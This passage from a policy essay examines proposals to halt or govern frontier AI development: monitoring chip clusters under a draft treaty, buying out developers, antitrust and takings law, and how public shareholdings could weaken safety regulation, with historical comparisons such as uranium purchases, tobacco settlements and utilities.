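Chips are the best place to start. Under the MIRI draft, states would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings. Companies could still own the chips and use them for permitted work. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find data centres with 100,000 such chips and can probably find those with 10,000, but would struggle to find those with fewer than 100.

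Inspection would have to be continuous, because a data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach the banned level of training in little more than a day, and one with 100,000 could do it in under three hours. Inspectors could slow cheating by connecting the chips with low-capacity cables, which are good enough for running a finished model but not for training a large new one. Developers also rent chips, so a contract that covered only a developer's own data centres would miss much of its computing power.

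The MIRI draft allows governments to buy chips outright or offer owners cheap electricity for moving them to a monitored site. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price and destroy them to prevent secret repairs. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, would have financed the inspecting agency through contributions based on what each country pays the United Nations.

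People are harder to monitor than chips, but not many would need monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the work depends on perhaps a few hundred of them. They propose that American and Chinese officials interview former researchers and track their jobs and whereabouts. Auditors could also work inside organisations that used to do AI research. As a precedent, they cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects, so that other countries would not hire them to build weapons.

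Paying the staff would cost much less than paying shareholders. Salaries of $1 million a year for all 5,000 staff would total $5 billion a year, while interest on $600 billion at 4 percent is $24 billion a year. Noncompete agreements alone would be less useful, because California, where most American developers are based, generally refuses to enforce them. The state makes an exception for people who sell their stake in a business, so a buyer could get stronger promises from founders and staff by purchasing their shares.

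A developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, so a buyer should assume that existing models will survive and try to prevent further training. Preventing training may not be enough, because existing models can do research. Scher and colleagues point out that verifying that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. They thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter, but by June 2026 Anthropic was warning that AI was speeding up its own development. A contract signed now would have to restrict what existing models could work on, and inspectors would have to check that work as well as the chips.

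### Uranium from Russian warheads

The most successful purchase of dangerous material had few of these problems. Under an agreement signed in 1993 and completed in 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and the United States bought it as fuel for nuclear power stations. Russia received about $17 billion, or $850,000 for each warhead's worth of uranium.

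American monitors could watch the dilution, and nobody could use the diluted uranium in a weapon without enriching it again. The buyer also had a use for the uranium, and electricity companies eventually covered most of the cost. But the deal nearly broke down over the value of the natural uranium used in it, and in 1998 Congress had to provide $325 million to keep it going.

AI chips are the nearest equivalent to the uranium that Russia sold after the Cold War. A government could buy them, limit them to running existing models and rent them out, which would recover some of its money. Paying developers for their prospects is different because the buyer would intend nobody to use what it bought. Russia also no longer needed the uranium it sold and kept enough for thousands of weapons, whereas a leading developer would be giving up the work it values most.

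### Preventing a return

The reward for cheating is greatest after everyone else has stopped. Suppose all three developers have agreed to leave for $600 billion each, paid over many years. One considers resuming in secret and is sure it would win the $1,800 billion prize unless inspectors caught it. If caught, it would lose the prize and every payment still due.

A developer gets $600 billion if it keeps its promise and $2,400 billion if it cheats without being caught, so it will be tempted to cheat unless the chance of being caught is above 75 percent. After half the money has been paid, this threshold rises to 86 percent because the developer has less left to lose. If the buyer paid everything on the first day, it would have no money left to withhold. Payments should therefore start small and grow.

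The host state could add a heavier penalty. If a developer caught cheating also forfeited its ordinary business, worth $400 billion, a 64 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating at the start. Payment alone is a weak guarantee in all of these cases, and a common fund that could not enforce criminal law or seize a company would depend on host states to do so.

A host state might also change its mind. Under the MIRI draft, a state could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable its large chip clusters or hand them over. A buyback contract could similarly require a developer to repay the money and surrender its chips if a new government released the developer from its promise.

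### Paying a rival to stop

If B and C paid A to leave the race, they would probably break American competition law. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court considered a deal in which one company stopped offering bar exam courses in Georgia, and its former competitor there paid it part of the revenue. The price of a course rose from $150 to more than $400 after the deal. The Court held that the agreement was illegal in itself, without asking whether it had any benefits.

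Agreements between competitors to limit output usually receive the same treatment, as Felstead explains. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Payments to delay cheaper versions of patented drugs have fallen under this rule since *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), partly because a patent already gives its owner some right to exclude others. AI developers have no comparable right to stop each other from developing AI.

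Safety would not necessarily be a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks that a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mainly on outsiders, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court. A company that lost would owe three times the damage it had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

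Companies have already been sued over an alleged agreement to slow down that involved no payment. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly welcomed an essay by Amodei, and that subscribers would get less for their money. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, and Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. A signed contract with a payment attached would be much stronger evidence of an agreement than an exchange of public statements.

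The developers have found little support for an exemption from competition law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and regulators for one broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to limit development together. Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. But many of these experts favoured official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan.

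A buyback is legally safer if a government is the buyer. American competition law does not apply to the federal government, and Felstead notes that companies obeying a law that orders them to stop are not conspiring. A common fund owned by foreign states would have a weaker legal position. Even if each developer signed a separate contract with the fund, an offer that took effect only when all three accepted would make each developer's promise depend on the others'. Felstead sees a similar problem with developers signing separately with a shared auditor, although that is easier to defend than a direct agreement. The conditional offer that best deals with holdouts may therefore need an act of Congress.

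### When a ban would require compensation

If Congress is going to legislate anyway, it could ban the work without paying the developers. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, but courts have often allowed the government to prohibit harmful or unwanted activities without paying. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when the state banned alcohol. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to mines more useful in the war. The Court held in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken over the mines.

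A ban on large training runs would resemble these cases. Developers would keep their chips, existing models and ordinary business, which in the example is worth $400 billion. They could still sue. Since 1978, courts have considered how much an owner loses, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. The developers' value would fall by 60 percent, from $1,000 billion to $400 billion, but in 1915 the Supreme Court allowed a ban on brickmaking that cut the value of a site by more than 90 percent. Investors would also struggle to argue that they never expected regulation, because the developers themselves have often warned of disaster.

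The government would have to pay if it took the chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required compensation when officials claimed part of a farmer's raisin crop, and the same principle should cover chips. Scher and colleagues suggest the United States might use this power of compulsory purchase to gather chips in one place. Forcing a developer to disclose its research to a foreign inspector could also count as a taking, since the Court recognised trade secrets as property in 1984.

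A promise to protect a common fund's shares can also make a ban expensive for the host state. Unless the contract exempts general safety rules, the state would have to compensate the fund when those rules reduce the value of the shares.

The possibility of an unpaid ban also lowers the price of a buyback. If the developers thought there was a 50% chance of a ban before anyone won, each company's chance of winning would be worth $300 billion instead of $600 billion, and a single offer to all three would cost $900 billion. Governments might find that price worth paying if the developers' cooperation avoided years of lobbying and lawsuits. A fund can't ban anything, so it could get this discount only if a host state were willing to threaten a ban.

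### Stepping aside and merging

OpenAI once promised in its charter, without being paid, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise is unlikely to work as written. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and its shareholders would get nothing in return if it stepped aside. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, which could raise the same competition problems as other deals between rivals. An agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) requires the restructured company to keep publishing the charter. But Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention of stepping aside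 in the principles that OpenAI issued in April 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman co-wrote and which was published on 30 November, calls for shared safety standards but also argues that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

A merger would give shareholders a better reason to stop competing. In the single-company version of Bostrom's proposal, the chosen firm might buy its rivals, and its official backing would let it raise the money cheaply.

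In the example, the merged company would be worth $3,000 billion, with $1,200 billion from ordinary business and $1,800 billion from the prize. If each set of shareholders received a third, they would each have $1,000 billion, as they did before. The merger would require no cash, and the company would have no domestic rival to hurry it. However, it would still be doing the dangerous work, and a developer abroad could keep the race going. A and B might also merge first, which would strengthen C's bargaining position. If C then had an even chance of the prize, it would be worth $1,300 billion, and its shareholders would want 43 percent of the final company.

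Bostrom suggests the US government could agree not to enforce competition law against the mergers. Such an agreement would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so Congress would probably have to approve the plan. The plan would also create a monopoly over what might become the most valuable technology, and customers might pay higher prices for a long time.

### Whether developers deserve the money

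Many people would object to paying developers at all. The companies chose to build something that their own leaders had called dangerous, and a buyback would make their owners rich for stopping. Other industries would also learn that creating a danger can be profitable. Britain faced a similar objection, in a far worse case, when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. The government paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of its annual spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

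Supporters can reply that the owners already have the $600 billion, in shares they could sell tomorrow. Paying them the same amount would make them no richer, and if it prevented a catastrophe, the money would be well spent whether or not they deserved it. This reply is strong when the buyer has no legal power over the developer, because without payment the work may continue.

The case for paying the full market value of a developer's shares is weaker where a government could ban the work. The shares are worth so much partly because developers don't have to pay for the danger they create. Suppose a developer's shares are worth $600 billion and its work has a 3 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $300 billion, so a buyer who thought the developer had no right to impose that risk would subtract this amount and offer $300 billion. If the chance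 were 6 percent, the buyer would offer nothing.

No developer would sell at that price voluntarily, but a host state could combine a ban with limited compensation. It might refund the money outside investors had put in, but not the profits they had hoped for, and support staff while they found other work. Pension funds would recover their money, and researchers would have less reason to go abroad. Founders would lose most of their paper wealth, which would make the scheme fairer but also give them a strong reason to fight it.

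## How to keep shareholders from weakening safety rules

Governments are responsible for banning dangerous AI work and blocking the release of unsafe models, but a government that owns part of a developer loses money when it does either. At worst, officials would approve a system they would have stopped if their government had no stake in it, and the resulting accident would harm people all over the world. This could happen without bribery, because evidence about a new model is often unclear and officials who are counting on its profits have a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation.

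The newsletter post *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?* lists government decisions that owning a stake in a developer would compromise, including whether to investigate the developer for suppressing competition, whether to require expensive safety tests before a release, and whether to pass privacy laws that restrict the data it can use.

Voters might push in the same direction. Universal Asset Owners predicts that an AI dividend would give voters a reason to protect AI profits, since households defend a cheque they are used to receiving. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, halved the state's oil dividend, and two years later his successor won office after promising larger dividends. Voters would probably fight harder for a larger AI dividend. If the US government owned 5 percent of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and paid out a twentieth of the stake's value each year,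 each American would get about $28 a year. Senator Sanders's fund would pay more than $1,000, roughly what Alaska paid in 2025.

### How a stake changes a decision

Suppose a developer wants to release a system that would bring the public $10 billion in benefits and its owners $200 billion in profit, but an accident would cost the world $1,000 billion. A regulator that counts all the harm and has no stake in the developer should allow the release only if the chance of an accident is below 1 percent, because a 1 percent chance makes the expected harm equal to the public's $10 billion benefit.

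A public stake gives the regulator a share of the profit to weigh against the harm. A host state may also count only the harm to its own people, which in this example is a fifth of the total. The highest risk a government accepts is then (10 + 200s)/H, where s is its stake and H is the harm it counts, in billions of dollars.

| Public stake | Highest risk accepted by a body that counts all the harm | Highest risk accepted by a host state that bears a fifth of it |
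|---|---|---|
| None | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 5 percent | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 percent | 3 percent | 15 percent |
| 50 percent | 11 percent | 55 percent |

Owning shares raises the tolerance for risk in both columns. Even a 5 percent stake doubles it, but only because the profit in this example is much larger than the public's benefit. If the public gained $100 billion instead of $10 billion, a 5 percent stake would raise the first body's limit only from 10 to 11 percent.

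Counting everyone's losses matters just as much. A common fund whose members together bore all the harm would accept a 3 percent risk if it owned 10 percent of the developer, while a host state that owned nothing would accept 5 percent. The fund would be less cautious than that host state only if it owned more than 20 percent of the developer.

However, the host state, not the fund, would decide whether to release the system. If the host owned a fifth of a fund that held a tenth of the developer, it would have an indirect stake of 2 percent, and its limit would rise from 5 to 7 percent. The fund would therefore make the host a little less careful, unless the other members had a say or the host had to pay for damage abroad. A liability of $80 billion for harm in other countries would bring its limit back to 5 percent.

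Host states also gain from a developer's profits without owning shares, because they tax those profits. At the US rate of 21 percent, the government would collect $42 billion from this release, raising a host state's limit from 5 to 26 percent. A 5 percent stake in the remaining profit would raise it only to 30 percent. For a foreign government that collects no tax from the developer, the shares would be a new reason to favour the release.

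Defenders of public stakes can reply that profits are real benefits. They go partly to pension savers, and they come from customers who wanted the product. A body that weighed everyone's gains equally would count the full $210 billion and accept a risk of 21 percent. On that view, a regulator that ignores profit is too strict, and a small stake brings it closer to the right level of risk. Leaving taxes aside, a host state would have to own more than 16 percent of the developer before it accepted too much risk.

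Profits deserve some weight, but probably less than this. Part of the $200 billion might come from rivals or from workers the system replaced, and so would not be new wealth. If half of it did, the limit would fall from 21 to 11 percent. Most of the people harmed by an accident would also own little or none of the developer. A government that wants its regulator to consider profits can write that into the rules, with a stated weight, without buying shares.

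### The argument over public stakes

The American proposals of 2026 drew criticism from both left and right. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share Senator Bernie Sanders's goals but not his method. They expect public ownership to encourage a government to remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI even where it is unsuitable. They also suspect that AI billionaires are willing to give up shares because favourable policies would bring them more in return. Roughly, a company that gives away 5 percent of itself gains overall if the gift prevents rules that would have cost it more than 5 percent of its value.

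A column distributed by Bloomberg News (2026) argues that such conflicts would reduce the fund's returns and make American AI less competitive. It also argues that private investors can already finance the industry. In 2026, CEPR, a research institute in Washington, opposed giving President Trump more power over AI, predicting corruption and little concern for public safety.

The US government acquired 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and its conduct since then gives some idea of how it behaves as a shareholder. In the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby describes a New York Times report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then called Elon Musk, Apple's Tim Cook and others to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips. By July 2026 the share price had risen almost 400 percent. The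 government was promoting a company it partly owned, but it also wanted an alternative to Taiwanese chips, so Lutnick might have made the calls even without the stake. Finding customers for a company is also different from excusing it from a safety rule.

General Motors is a closer comparison. The federal government owned about 60 percent of the carmaker after rescuing it in 2009, and sold its last shares in December 2013. About two months later, GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that the company's compensation fund eventually linked to 124 deaths. The federal road-safety agency had considered the problem and decided not to open an investigation in 2007, before the government owned any GM shares, and again in 2010, when the government was a large shareholder. Government ownership therefore may not explain the 2010 decision.

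Supporters think the critics neglect a more important question. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) ask whether the public will have any real say in how a few companies remake work and public debate. They point out that governments in Europe and Asia have long owned parts of large companies, including Volkswagen and Renault, and credit these stakes with limiting the movement of jobs abroad. Senator Sanders makes a similar case for voting shares and board seats, which he says would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens".

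A host state can already block a dangerous release by law. Board seats would give it better information and a say over who runs the company, which could help when a developer is hiding a problem. But a host that owned half the developer, as in the example, would have much less reason to stop a release, even though it would be better able to.

Volkswagen's record is also less encouraging than Wilkins and Tucker suggest. The German state of Lower Saxony had 20 percent of the votes and two seats on the supervisory board while the company was fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. American regulators, whose government owned no part of Volkswagen, exposed the cheating in 2015. The state's stake did not prevent the fraud, though it may not have caused it, since carmakers without a state shareholder also broke emissions rules.

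Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. Sanders and Schneier would pursue those two aims separately, by taxing AI companies, for instance on their data centres' energy use, and by having public institutions build models that private ones would have to match. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model that they consider far more transparent than its commercial rivals but not a serious competitor in ability. Taxes avoid giving the government a reason to protect one company in particular, but they do not remove the conflict of interest, since revenue from an energy tax grows as companies build more data centres.

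### Who controls a windfall

Who controls the money can matter as much as who legally owns it. A windfall clause is meant to make the AI race less intense by shrinking the winner's reward. Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that it could instead intensify the race, because the winning company's chief executive would probably choose where the money went.

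A founder who owns a tenth of a company could ordinarily spend 10 percent of its profits. If the company has promised to give away half its profits, the founder would have only 5 percent to spend personally but might direct another 50 percent to favourite causes. An executive with strong political interests could prefer this, and would then have more reason to hurry. Losing would also be worse, because a defeated rival who owned some of the winner's shares through an index fund would see part of the gains go to causes that someone else had chosen.

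The same thing could happen under the lower scale of payments that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. On a profit of $2 trillion, the company would owe $170.8 billion. A founder with a tenth of the shares would give up about $17 billion and might control the full $170.8 billion.

One reader objected that the original proposal would pay the money into a trust that the developer did not control. Larks replied that no company appeared to have set up a binding trust, and that managers would have a lot of influence over its design. Oversight by the board would not help much either, because a board might stop the chief executive from spending the money on personal luxuries but would probably not interfere with the choice of causes.

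Larks's preferred remedy is for all developers to name the same beneficiaries in advance. The candidates include the United Nations, the US government, and everyone on earth, through equal cash payments. Developers could also name the investors in every AI developer, which would reduce the incentive to race but probably break competition law.

A common fund with a fixed payout formula mostly answers this objection, because the winner cannot redirect the money. The problem would return if one member could decide each year what the fund paid for. In the release example, a host state that owned a fifth of the fund but controlled all its spending might act as if its stake were 10 percent instead of 2. It would then accept a 15 percent risk instead of 7 percent.

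### Publicly owned utilities

The best statistical evidence on whether governments regulate what they own more leniently comes from American environmental law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same rules. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

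The regression adjusted for differences between facilities, such as their size, past violations and the income of the surrounding county, as well as for differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent breach of air rules | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
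| Health violations at water utilities | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Testing and reporting violations at water utilities | 29 percent more | Yes |
| Any punishment after an air breach | 1 percent less likely | No |
| Fine after an air breach | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percent less likely | No |

The differences in air violations are small in absolute terms, about one percentage point each. When Konisky and Teodoro included all other large sources of air pollution, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant. They suspect that those facilities varied too much for a fair comparison.

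Their explanation is mostly political and has little to do with profit. A public utility needs political approval to raise money for cleaner equipment, while a private company can more easily pass the cost on to customers. Regulators also hesitate to fine a public agency because the taxpayers they are supposed to protect would pay the fine. Public agencies also have political allies. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

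Only part of this would apply to a fund that owned a tenth of an AI developer. The developer's managers would still raise money from private investors and would not need a legislature's permission to spend it on safety. A fine would still cost the company far more than it cost the public. If a member government fined the developer $3 billion, the fund's stake would lose about $300 million in value, while the government would collect the whole fine. The political alliances would be a greater worry, because a developer partly owned by dozens of governments could ask any of them to argue against a strict rule.

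Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky himself warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from the study. Still, it should concern anyone designing a fund, because regulators seem to have been gentler with public owners even when the owner was a different government. Most of the publicly owned power plants belonged to local governments, while federal and state agencies enforced the law.

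### Tobacco settlement money

American states gained a financial interest in cigarette sales almost by accident. In 1998, 46 of them settled lawsuits against the largest tobacco companies, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. The payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes the companies sell nationally. States that had sued the industry for making their residents ill now depended on it for money, and several borrowed against future payments.

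In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading people who smoked light cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, and it warned that it might then be unable to make a $2.6 billion payment due to the states. More than 30 state attorneys general asked the court to accept a smaller bond, and the court agreed. Illinois's highest court later overturned the verdict.

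Yet states also kept discouraging smoking. They repeatedly raised cigarette taxes, and many banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 24 percent in 1998 to about 11 percent in 2023. Nobody can know whether the same states would have acted faster without the settlement money. But their record suggests that they were more willing to protect the companies from bankruptcy than to protect cigarette sales.

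The way states divide the settlement may have helped, because each receives a fixed percentage of a national total. If a state that gets 2 percent of the money reduces smoking enough to cut the total by $100 million, it loses only $2 million. In a common fund, too, a member that imposes a costly rule on a developer bears only a small part of the fund's loss.

Members of an AI fund might similarly tolerate gradual tightening but resist a ban or a court judgment that could ruin a developer. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would establish in advance that a company with a public shareholder gets no automatic rescue and no exemption from liability, competition or insolvency law. Such rules are easy to announce when no developer is in trouble, but they would be tested if one in which the government owned $50 billion of shares was about to fail.

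### Airlines with the same shareholders

A common fund would own shares in competing developers. Economists have studied a similar pattern among airlines, where the same large investment managers hold shares in several carriers. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, examined how ticket prices on US routes varied with the overlap between airlines' shareholders from 2001 to 2014, and estimated that common ownership had raised prices by 3 to 7 percent. They also found higher prices on routes where BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another investment manager was expected to increase the overlap most.

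Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. Azar and his co-authors had used a measure that combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route. Dennis and his co-authors found that the passenger shares, not the ownership, accounted for the link with prices. They also questioned how the earlier study treated the shareholders of bankrupt airlines, who may have had little control.

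If common ownership weakens competition, an AI fund might slow the race at the expense of AI companies' customers. If it doesn't, customers have less to fear, but the fund also has less influence over the race. A fund with non-voting shares would probably have less effect than the airlines' shareholders, who can vote on directors. Neither study shows how common owners respond to safety rules. Investors who own shares in every company in an industry might welcome a limit that let all the companies raise prices, but they would also have reason to fight a rule that reduced all the companies' profits.

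### Five safeguards

A fund can limit these conflicts through its shares, managers and payouts. All five safeguards can fail without anyone formally breaking the rules, so the members should decide in advance what would count as evidence of failure.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Governments ordering a developer to hurry | Private meetings between members and developers about pending safety rules |
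| Independent managers | Ministers choosing investments for political reasons | Members dismiss managers after an unpopular sale, or relax the rules to avoid one |
| Shares in every developer | Favouritism towards one company | Members oppose rules that apply to the whole industry |
| Separation from regulators | Officials profiting from their own decisions | The regulator shortens tests or overrules its technical staff without publishing reasons |
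| Delayed or conditional payouts | Quick profits from unsafe releases | Almost every model passes, or members deny that accidents have happened |

**Non-voting shares.** Kalash would cap or suspend a government's votes and either avoid board seats or give them to independent trustees. This would stop a member from using the fund to push a developer into an early release, but Universal Asset Owners notes that a large shareholder without votes "still has the regulator's phone". The risks in the earlier table would also remain, because they depend on profit, not votes.

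A fund that gives up its votes also gives up the chance to vote for caution. A compromise would be a class of share whose only power is to delay a release until further tests are done. The host state might accept this more readily than ordinary voting rights, although foreign members could still abuse it to hold back a developer that competes with their own.

The US government made the bank stakes it acquired in the 2008 financial crisis temporary and largely non-voting. *The Shareholder's Brake*, a 2026 commentary, argues that this mostly worked because the government wanted solvent banks both as regulator and as owner. With AI, however, a safety rule may directly reduce the owner's profit. Selling the shares after a few years would also defeat the purpose of a fund meant to last until transformative AI arrives.

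Independent professional managers can protect a fund from ministers who want to reward a friendly company, but they are less likely to stop the fund from harming the public. Sanders and Schneier observe that American public pension funds have a duty to earn returns, which overwhelms any intention to use their shares in the public interest. A manager with the same duty would have reason to lobby against expensive safety rules. The fund's founding agreement should therefore forbid managers from lobbying on safety and require them to publish their contacts with regulators.

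Members could also tell the managers to sell their shares in any developer that failed a safety standard. Norway's fund has long excluded some companies on ethical grounds. But in November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies. When a holding becomes very valuable, its owners may change the standard instead of selling. An AI fund could make this harder by requiring a large majority of members to approve any change to the standard, and by delaying the change for two years.

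A government that owns shares in only one developer has a reason to favour it over the others. Owning shares in every developer largely removes that reason and reduces the money the government loses when a single release is blocked. Suppose a regulator stops the system in the example and customers turn to other developers, which earn three-quarters of the lost profit. A fund that owns 5 percent of every developer would then lose $2.5 billion instead of $10 billion. If the fund counted all the harm, the highest risk it would accept would fall from 2 percent to 1.25 percent.

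When a rule delays every developer, no rival can pick up the lost profit, so diversified owners have the most reason to resist industry-wide limits. These limits are also the most likely to slow a race. Member states' votes in international negotiations would be worth watching. If states that used to support strict standards began to oppose them after joining the fund, without new evidence about safety, the fund would be a plausible cause.

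**Separation from regulators.** Kalash proposes that a separate public fund hold any shares, so that no ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI would own them. Universal Asset Owners adds an independent ownership agency, reports to the legislature, limits on what ministers can tell the agency to do, and exit rules agreed in advance. It concedes that these measures do not remove the political trade-off. The same cabinet usually sets the regulator's budget and spends the fund's dividends. The experience of the American utilities also suggests that regulators may be lenient even towards property owned by another government.

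A common fund could go further by paying no host state dividends from its own developers. The United States would receive dividends from the fund's Chinese shares, and China from its American ones. Each would still gain from the other's success, but neither would earn dividends by approving an unsafe model at home, though both would still collect taxes from their own companies. The United States would probably refuse, because its developers are worth much more than China's, so it would give up the larger payout.

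Leniency would be hard to prove. Konisky and Teodoro could compare thousands of facilities, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and a regulator may make only a few major decisions a year. The regulator should therefore publish its reasons for each decision, including any disagreement among its staff, and let evaluators with no financial interest repeat the important tests.

The fund could hold each year's profits for several years and cancel the payout if an accident occurred. This works better when the shareholder's stake is large. If the host state in the example owned half the developer and would lose its $100 billion of profit after an accident, the highest risk it would accept would fall from 55 to about 37 percent. If it owned 5 percent, the limit would fall only from 10 to 9.5 percent, because the $10 billion of profit it could lose is small compared with the $200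 billion of harm it would already suffer in an accident.

Conditions that apply before a release should work better. Suppose members received no profits from any model that went on sale before it had passed independent tests. A host state could no longer earn dividends by letting a developer skip the tests, so the highest risk it accepted for an untested model would return to 5 percent, whatever its stake. The fund would have to withhold that money permanently, perhaps by giving it to safety research, because members would still expect to receive any money it saved for later.

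Members and developers would then have reason to weaken the tests instead. Members would prefer evaluators who approve models quickly, and developers could train their models to do well on a familiar set of questions. States and organisations with no claim on the fund should appoint the evaluators and pay them the same amount whether a model passes or fails. The evaluators should also change the tests regularly without warning the developers.

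Cancelling payouts after an accident would also give every member a financial reason to deny that one had occurred. If a developer discovered that a model had been stolen or a safeguard had failed, dozens of governments might want it to keep quiet. The fund could reduce this temptation by withholding only a small part of the payout when a developer promptly reported an accident, and all of it when an outsider discovered one that the developer had hidden.
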